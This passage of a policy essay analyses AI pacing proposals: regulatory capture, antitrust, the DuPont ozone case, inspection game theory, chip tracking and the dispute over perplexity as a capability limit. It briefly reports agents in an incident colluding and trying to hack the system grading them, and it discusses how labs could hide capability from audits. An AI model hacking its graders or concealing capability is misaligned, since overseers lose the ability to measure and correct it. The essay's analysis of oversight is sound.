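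Industries also use the state to restrict substitutes. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and railroads pressed for limits on the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. In AI, a license would control entry, and the closest substitutes for a leading company's paid models are open-weight models.

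Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A later appreciation in ProMarket says his most famous line claims too much. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can do good and still favor large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established firms can afford more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. The milder version fits AI better, because a safety law could reduce a real danger while also helping the leading companies.

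In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained why a market leader might prefer that strategy to a price war. A price war costs the largest seller the most, because it loses money on more sales. A mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the leader almost nothing, and the leader can profit immediately even if the rivals survive. It can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the market price rises by more than its average cost. In their example from the Pennington antitrust case, an industry-wide wage contract raised every firm's costs but did more harm to small firms that relied on labor than to large firms that relied on machines. A developer therefore cannot prove its sincerity just by showing that a rule would cost it money too.

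Some supporters of a rule may want it for moral reasons while others want it for profit. The title of Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. When Yandle reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. Both motives can also exist within one AI company, if its researchers fear a catastrophe and its executives like the market that a rule would leave them.

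### A fixed compliance cost

Suppose a safety law requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on audits, reports and staff. That is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and 0.1% for one that takes in $10 billion. If both previously had a 15% profit margin, the small company goes from a $7.5 million profit to a $2.5 million loss, while the large company's profit falls from $1.5 billion to $1.49 billion.

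If the small company closes, the leader may even come out ahead. The leader's models are already trained, so suppose it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales. It would then recover the $10 million by winning $20 million, or 40%, of the small company's business.

A cost of this kind is fixed, so it does not rise with each sale. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that earlier theory dealt mostly with costs that do. A cost per sale raises the price a small rival has to charge, whereas a fixed cost mainly helps the leader by closing rivals or discouraging new ones. The companies most at risk are those near break-even and those that do not exist yet, and the latter have no one to lobby for them.

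Legislators can change the result by setting a threshold. California's SB 53 applies its most extensive requirements only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The table applies the revenue threshold to the $10 million cost, assuming that each company has trained a model above the computing threshold.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | With a $500 million threshold |
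|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | Exempt |
| $490 million | About 2% | Exempt |
| $510 million | About 2% | About 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the threshold, the leader pays $10 million and the $50 million company pays nothing, which gives the small company a slight advantage. Companies that have just crossed the threshold are still at a disadvantage, because they pay 2% of their revenue, about twenty times the leader's share. A leader that wanted to slow its nearest challengers might like that, but 2% of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that can train a frontier model.

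Thresholds based on computing power or training costs, such as SB 1047's, can apply to a new company that has rich investors and few customers. For a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $1 billion training run, the $10 million compliance cost is 20% of revenue but only 1% of the cost of training. The share of training cost is a better guide to whether the startup can compete. Thomas argues on similar grounds that compliance costs are no real barrier at the frontier, where models already cost billions of dollars to train. But a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless someone updates it.

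Stigler's own evidence suggests that such exemptions are normal. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they often get better terms than large firms. Under the oil import program, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest received 3.8%. A leading developer that wanted to exclude startups would have to overcome political sympathy for small business.

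### The charge against AI developers

Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, applied Yandle's theory to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He said the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if government barriers protected them from startups and open-source models. That October Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who also backs startups, said that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. All three critics had commercial interests too, since Meta was giving its models away and the startups that Andreessen's firm and Ng backed needed cheap models.

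Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. OpenAI had already proposed to exempt models below a high capability threshold, and Amodei later asked for the same tests for open and closed models. These replies answer the charge about startups better than the charge about open-weight models. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that runs its model on its own servers could already comply, but a company that has published the weights could not, because other people have copies. A revenue threshold would not help a publisher as large as Meta. Salop and Scheffman described this kind of requirement, which costs the leader almost nothing and excludes a rival product. It is also a sensible safety rule if the model really is dangerous.

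Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this objection to Amodei's September 2026 essay. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic was winning the race when it called for pacing, and it wanted governments to make everyone do the testing it already did. Karpf concludes that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

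Karpf is also skeptical about evaluators who have desks inside the company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people around them to apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, he expects the money to come from people invested in Anthropic's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal. He thinks bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

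The weak bill that Anthropic circulated a month later fits Karpf's prediction. Amodei's November outline fits it less well, because its vetoes and liability would apply to Anthropic too. The complaint that Anthropic wants to impose its own practices on others is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. A company that fears a danger will usually take precautions before the law requires them, so a law requiring them will cost it less than it costs its rivals. An insincere company can end up in the same position.

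### An agreed slowdown as a cartel

An agreement among the leaders could work as a cartel, in which competitors agree to compete less, even if it excluded nobody. Suppose two developers each spend $40 billion a year on new models, mostly to avoid falling behind each other. If they agree to halve their spending, each saves $20 billion and may keep the same customers, whose models improve more slowly. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* presents such savings as a benefit. Salop and Scheffman add that if newcomers cannot easily enter an industry, even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the industry's profits.

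A developer that wants a slowdown to save money really is a reluctant racer. It would be honest in making the race argument, but might not be in claiming to act for safety. Outsiders who care mainly about whether a company will keep to a slowdown may not mind this motive, but they should expect the company's support to fade if racing becomes profitable again.

Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends on its form. Suppose the leader scores 100 on a measure of capability and a follower scores 80. If a rule lets both improve by 10% a year, the leader stays 25% ahead. If nobody may pass 110 until safeguards are ready, the follower can catch up. OpenAI's proposal for capability limits resembles the second rule, so it is harder to explain as an attempt to protect the leaders. A waiting period that delays every developer equally would protect them more.

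Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause is a hard case because a court could readily see it as a restriction on output, which the act was meant to prevent. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to AGI first. Felstead thinks even this promise might be illegal if OpenAI carried it out with a rival's consent.

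Existing antitrust protections are poorly suited to cooperation on AI safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research but excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects sharing information about cyber threats, which may or may not include AI safety research. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would amend the cooperative research act to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and outside review.

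Thomas would let developers coordinate through an industry body under a federal agency, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Congress gave that arrangement a legal basis, so brokers can agree on standards of conduct without antitrust liability. The arrangement failed in the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, when researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their trading margins wide. Regulators responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing board. An AI body might have only a dozen members, which would make collusion easier to arrange but also easier to watch.

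Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, antitrust law allows competitors to lobby for a statute together, even if they hope it will hurt other companies. If Congress then orders every developer to slow down, they can all comply without a private agreement. Antitrust is therefore a good reason for developers to prefer a law to a pact, but it doesn't excuse opposing both. A developer that wants a pact can also show that it has a specific plan by asking the Justice Department to review it in advance.

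### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

DuPont, an American chemical company, once had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont lobbied against early regulation but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

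The United States banned most CFC aerosols by 1978, while European governments let their producers keep selling them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. DuPont therefore had evidence that restraint in one country would move business to another. It helped organize an industry alliance against further American rules, and it stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s.

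Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It estimated that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if companies had the right incentives. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) argues that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front.

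This was much better evidence than an endorsement of a distant agency. DuPont named its own product, governments were already working toward a treaty, and its competitors disagreed. But DuPont favored only a mild limit. It wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while American regulators wanted 10, and it preferred the treaty partly because domestic rules might have been stricter. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut by 1998, and DuPont supported the final text. In early March 1988, it was still telling senators that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study. Later that month, after a scientific panel found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

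DuPont also stood to make money. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At first, only large chemical companies could make the substitutes. Customers would not switch while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Maxwell and Briscoe describe its alliance with environmentalists as one of "the green and the greedy" and identify small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers.

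The historian Edward Parson thinks such accounts exaggerate how ready the substitutes were. In a reply published in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says DuPont's 1986 shift was a response to the science. The company had reported in 1979 that substitutes would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research, and it had little to add to that report in 1986. American producers protested loudly when their government sought cuts of 50% or more, and the important technical advances came after the treaty.

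Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. His description matches a paper that Maxwell co-wrote. In their 1997 study, Maxwell and Briscoe claim only that DuPont had made limited progress and expected its research skills to give it an advantage.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. called Parson's claims "way overstated" in a reply quoted in *Lost in ozone again* (2011). Dialogue Earth gives the same evidence. DuPont identified the leading substitute in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. In 1988, the head of its CFC division spoke of an opportunity for "a billion-pound market".

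The broader patent record supports Parson on timing. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compared patents on 14 substitute chemicals with patents on similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, or by 135% under a different statistical method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have had reason to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed, but Dugoua found a gradual rise with no initial spike. Her data cover the whole industry, so they do not rule out a head start for DuPont, and patents cannot show why the company wanted a treaty.

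Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who influenced both DuPont and the US government. Their influence helps explain DuPont's timing. CFC profits had been poor for years and DuPont already knew about the substitutes, yet it asked for limits only when the science and the threat of domestic regulation became stronger. Commercial advantage helps explain why DuPont moved before its European rivals, which knew the same science but had not lost their aerosol business. DuPont most likely took the danger seriously and also saw that it could profit from the solution.

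DuPont's 1986 statement was partly self-interested, but the treaty was still worth having. World production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. Dugoua argues that the modest first limit pushed companies to develop substitutes, which made stricter limits cheaper. Governments agreed on a complete ban in the early 1990s. DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that did not need DuPont's chemicals. Governments can accept a company's support for a good rule and still take back some of the advantage the company gains from it.

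### Rules that cost the leader most

Capture does weaken support as evidence of sincerity. In the earlier Bayes example, it raises the share of insincere companies that would back a bill, so support is less useful for telling them apart from sincere ones.

Regulatory capture explains less well why companies oppose rules after asking for them. OpenAI asked for AI licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 a year later, although the bill's paperwork would have cost a company of its size little. Capture could still explain this if OpenAI opposed the bill because it spared small developers and so gave OpenAI no protection from them, or if OpenAI only wants rules it has helped to write. Either may be true, but both imply that OpenAI asked for licensing for some purpose other than restraining the race.

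Support for a rule is better evidence of sincere concern when the rule's burden grows with a company's size or lead. If a regulator delays a new model and the delay costs the developer 5% of its annual sales, the $10 billion company loses $500 million and the $50 million company loses $2.5 million. Both lose the same share of their sales, whereas the $10 million paperwork cost took a share 200 times larger from the small company.

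| Provision | Who bears most of the burden | How a leader could still benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and safety plans | Small companies, unless exempt | It already has the staff and the documents |
| Liability for harm | Companies with many users and large assets | The law caps damages or protects companies that follow procedures |
| Power to block a release | The company with the most valuable new model | It has influence over the regulator |
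| Inspection | The company with the most valuable secrets | It chooses and pays the inspectors |
| Limits on internal use | The company with the best unreleased model | The limits start after it has trained its next model |

In the worst cases, liability is less of a burden than it looks. Thomas points out that a developer may discount a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it, because it could not pay the damages anyway. Limits on internal use are harder to escape, and they apply directly to recursive self-improvement, where a leading developer would gain most from having the best model.

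A power to block releases needs the most scrutiny, because it resembles the airline board's control over entry. A leading company with friends at the agency might welcome a veto that mostly stopped newcomers. Its support is more convincing if it also accepts published tests and evaluators it does not choose. The self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's October draft would not meet that standard, but the government-licensed ones in Amodei's November outline could.

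## The objection that the rules could not be verified

If a developer obeys a rule while its rival secretly breaks it, the developer is holding back alone, which every kind of racer ranks as the worst outcome. A reluctant racer can therefore want the race to stop and still refuse a rule that nobody can check. The objection is weak against a national law, because a regulator can demand documents, question employees and fine a company that lies. No authority has those powers over both the United States and China, so an agreement between them would need its own means of verification.

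### How much trust an agreement needs

As before, a developer gets T for racing alone, R for joint restraint, P for a joint race and S for holding back alone. Suppose it supports a rule and obeys it, and its rival obeys with probability q. The developer then expects qR + (1 − q)S. Without the rule both sides race and it gets P, so it should prefer the rule if

q > (P − S)/(R − S).

With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is one third. A developer could think its rival would probably cheat and still be better off with the rule. But if a rival that won in secret could dominate everyone else, S might be −5, and the threshold would rise to three quarters.

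Inspections lower the threshold even if they don't deter anyone, because an honest developer that learns of cheating can start racing again. If inspectors catch a cheating rival with probability d, early enough for the honest developer to catch up, that developer gets P when the rival is caught and S when it isn't. The threshold becomes (1 − d)(P − S) / [(R − P) + (1 − d)(P − S)]. With S = −5, a 50% chance of detection lowers it from 75% to 60%, and a 90% chance lowers it to 23%.

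The rival's decision depends on T. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gets T. If inspectors catch it, both sides go back to racing and it also pays a penalty F, which leaves it with P − F. Obeying gives it R, so cheating doesn't pay if

d > (T − R)/(T − P + F).

The table keeps R at 3 and P at 1 and varies the prize for cheating and the penalty.

| Payoff from undetected cheating (T) | Detection needed with no extra penalty | With F = 2 | With F = 10 |
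|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 78% | 64% | 37% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% | 89% |

Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world is claiming that T is enormous. A country with that much to gain from cheating would accept a high risk of getting caught, so inspections would have to be almost perfect or the penalty almost as large as the prize. At T = 100, a 50% chance of detection deters cheating only if F is above 95. The penalty also has to come before the cheat wins, because nobody may be able to impose it afterwards.

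The same formula requires much less of inspections if racing alone is dangerous for the racer. In the stag hunt, T is lower than R, so a side that cheats does worse even if it is never caught, and inspections only have to reassure each side about the other. This depends on the rival's own estimate of the danger. A developer that says superintelligence could kill everyone, and also that China would certainly cheat, is assuming that China's leaders don't believe the warning. That may be true, but it is a reason to try to persuade them as well as to inspect them.

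### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is the most detailed public text. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement relies mainly on tracking chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. Inspectors who know where the chips are also know where a large training run could happen.

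The draft sorts training runs by the total number of computing operations they use:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone can train without permission.

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the legal maximum, and California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties only above 10^26. People could keep using the models they already have.

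Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and informants. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would work, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would then need continuous physical access to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips could eventually reduce the number of visits, but the technology is at an early stage. Today an owner could decline to install the update.

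Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse their new surveillance powers. The United States would also lose its technological lead. A racer who wants to keep that lead would refuse the agreement for that reason alone, however good the inspections were, and should say so instead of blaming verification.

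They believed the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they wanted it in place before AI could automate AI research. They warned that after that point, governments would need to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive inspections. If recursive self-improvement has begun, as Amodei thinks, verifying a halt is probably harder now than when they wrote the draft.

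### What inspectors could miss

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many advanced chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the records began |
| Electricity use | Large data centers | Small clusters, and the purpose of the computing |
| Inspection of data centers | Large training runs at known sites | Sites that nobody has declared |
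| Evaluators inside companies | Training plans and internal use of new models | Work in another company or a secret government project |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden research and orders to conceal it | Projects in countries where speaking out is too dangerous |
| Intelligence agencies | Undeclared sites and officials' intentions | Well-hidden projects, and evidence too sensitive to share |

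How easily a computing cluster can be detected depends most on its size. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even before cooling, and a government would struggle to hide that from its rivals. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens.

Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If four methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret project and they work independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance of detection also grows over time, so a 20% chance each month becomes 74% over six months. Both figures are optimistic, because a government careful enough to fool inspectors will probably also be careful about its electricity records and its employees.

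Better algorithms are a more serious problem than concealment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The next table applies that rate to a model that needs 10^24 operations when the agreement starts, and assumes the same H100 speed as before.

| Years after the agreement starts | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 unmonitored H100s |
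|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

Within four years, a cluster too small for anyone to monitor could do in nine days what the agreement was meant to prevent. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Inspectors could lower the thresholds every year, but they would end up monitoring ordinary consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable and perhaps impossible.

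They would therefore ban the research itself. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for governments to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of secret research. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centers, so policing research is the least convincing part of the verification scheme. A developer has a much better case for doubting that a research ban could work than for doubting that anybody could find a data center the size of a factory.

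### Embedded evaluators

An inspector can't learn what a company does with a new model by counting chips. In his first pacing essay, Amodei proposed giving third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one of them. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

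Some commitments may be verifiable only by someone with inside access. One example is Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help build the next one. From outside, a data center looks the same whether the new model or the old one is writing research code, but someone with a staff account could read the logs and talk to the researchers.

Evaluators placed inside a company can observe only that company. They could make a pact among American companies reliable fairly soon, but an agreement with China would need evaluators approved by both countries and a way to look for AI projects outside the companies they monitor.

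### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei ranked three possible agreements with China by feasibility, with the ban on dangerous uses as the most feasible and the speed limit as the least. The order changes a little if we rank them by how easily each side could check the other's compliance.

| Agreement | Ease of checking | Main gap | Reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Easiest, because foreign evaluators can test the model that customers use | Models that a company keeps for itself | Moderate |
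| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Mixed, because evaluators can test public models but not secret programs | A small team using a private model | Small |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Hardest, because the evidence is inside the company | Hidden use of a new model for research | Possibly very large |

A ban on making biological weapons with AI is feasible mainly because a country would gain so little by breaking it, since the weapon could infect its own population. If the payoff from cheating while others comply (T) is only 3.1 when the payoff from mutual compliance (R) is 3, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, even without a penalty.

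The speed limit has the opposite problem. Amodei's point that it would sacrifice little strategic advantage depends on both countries obeying. A country that cheated would continue at full speed alone, and it could gain a huge advantage if recursive self-improvement turns a short lead into a long one. The agreement that would do the most about the race therefore also needs the best verification.

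In January 2026 Amodei doubted that anyone could hold authoritarian states to a slowdown. By September he wanted democratic governments to try, "to the extent this is possible". Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack had changed his mind. He wrote that agents in the attack sacrificed themselves for the good of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He thought every frontier developer should behave as if the incident had happened to them.

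Both reasons concern the danger of racing, not better inspections. Greater danger lowers P, which makes a less reliable agreement worth having. With R = 3 and S = −5, lowering P from 1 to −2 reduces the required chance of compliance from 75% to 38%. If a rival racing alone has also become more dangerous, so that S falls to −8, the required chance is 55%. Amodei's change of mind is therefore consistent even if he trusts China no more than he did in January. He still describes verification as a serious challenge, and his plan leaves open the method for the global step.

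### The dispute over perplexity

Limits on capability also require a measurement that rivals accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in the week before OpenAI proposed its evolving limits. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

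OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

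The measurement would have to be precise. At the recent rate, models would cross Pachocki's whole window in about seven weeks, so an error of 0.02 could make a rule start seven weeks early or late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but does not rule it out.

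Comparing companies' models is also awkward because Anthropic's divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove that difference, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think a third party could easily prepare a shared test.

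Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarized the drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's measure of overall capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on how low loss could go would have stopped the weaker model first.

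A company could also easily make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a new training objective or an unusual way of dividing up text was a trick. They would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

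Kaplan's third worry was that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, though that would still be more than any American law achieves now.

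Larsen and colleagues favor the cap despite all this, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their biggest reservation is that companies would keep inventing better algorithms while they waited. A company that left the agreement could then catch up with the old trend very quickly, and a thief could take the unused ideas. They would also limit research on pretraining algorithms, but that research is the hardest thing to inspect.

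Besides loss, Kaplan proposed tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track AI's share of the work of developing new models. These measurements reflect the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they require more judgment, so rivals would have more to dispute.

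The dispute reflects fairly well on both companies. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* and then published figures that competitors could use. Pachocki said this gave rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Kaplan backed his objections with data and offered alternatives, much as a sincere opponent of a bill would offer amendments. But each company calculated its own figures, and Pachocki did not say who would check them.

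### How the chemical industry helped to design inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows what an industry can do about a rule that is hard to verify. Its negotiators had to account for ordinary chemical plants that handle ingredients of chemical weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be used to make mustard gas. Inspectors would therefore have to enter commercial plants, and companies worried about their trade secrets.

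Chemical trade groups, including the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States, advised the negotiators on the inspection rules, and companies opened plants for trial inspections before the treaty was finished. The final text lets sites protect confidential information. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at one of its sites. The hosts may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, as long as they make a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. After the negotiations, the American association lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty.

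American chemical companies also had commercial reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so the companies would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out. They also had little to lose from the ban, since they did not sell nerve gas. AI developers would be helping to inspect their most valuable work, so they would probably find it harder to support such rules.

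Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop every violation. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the treaty's organization concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks after that. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because such a request is an open accusation. An AI agreement that relied on governments to accuse each other might have the same problem, which is a reason to make most inspections routine.

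Still, the example is a reply to developers that treat poor verification as a reason to do nothing. Verification methods improve when people work on them, and developers have the data centers, the engineers and the knowledge of how someone would cheat. A developer could offer one of its sites for a trial in which its engineers hide forbidden training runs among ordinary work and outside inspectors try to find them. If the inspectors found 18 out of 20, the result would be a rough estimate of d for that kind of site. The estimate would be an upper limit, because a state with years to prepare would hide its work better, but it would still be more useful to negotiators than a guess.

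### What developers have done about verification

| Developer | Contribution to verification | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and published its loss curve | It chooses the evaluators, and the figures are its own |
| OpenAI | Said it would follow on evaluators, and published the perplexity of 13 models | No outside judge of compliance |
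| Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX | Agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord | Less access than embedded evaluators would have, and no penalty for missing a deadline |
| Microsoft | Proposed in 2023 that data-center operators identify their customers | No law followed |

None of these arrangements lets China or the United States inspect laboratories in the other country. They are mostly suited to verifying a domestic agreement, and they make it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI in particular to oppose such an agreement as unverifiable.

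*Pacing the Frontier* is right to respond to poor verification by asking the government to help build the missing tools, although asking is a much smaller commitment for a company than lending inspectors a data center. Nvidia could contribute more than most companies. Its chips do far more of the world's AI computing than Huawei's, so a reliable way for them to report their location or workload would address a large part of the problem. Nvidia's chief executive opposes pacing, but he could support this work as insurance in case he is wrong.

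The objection remains strong against a US-China agreement to halt AI development permanently or strictly limit its speed. Nobody has shown how to detect a small, well-hidden project, or how to stop better algorithms from making small projects dangerous. A developer that believes a single undetected cheater would rule the world can sincerely reject even a good inspection scheme. It has much less reason to reject a temporary limit on very large training runs. Those runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could monitor them while improving their methods.

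Waiting for perfect verification is likely to make verification harder. Scher and colleagues point out that chips continue to spread and that governments may start building secret facilities as they realize what AI is worth. A developer that opposes an agreement now because nobody could verify it should expect that problem to be worse in two years.
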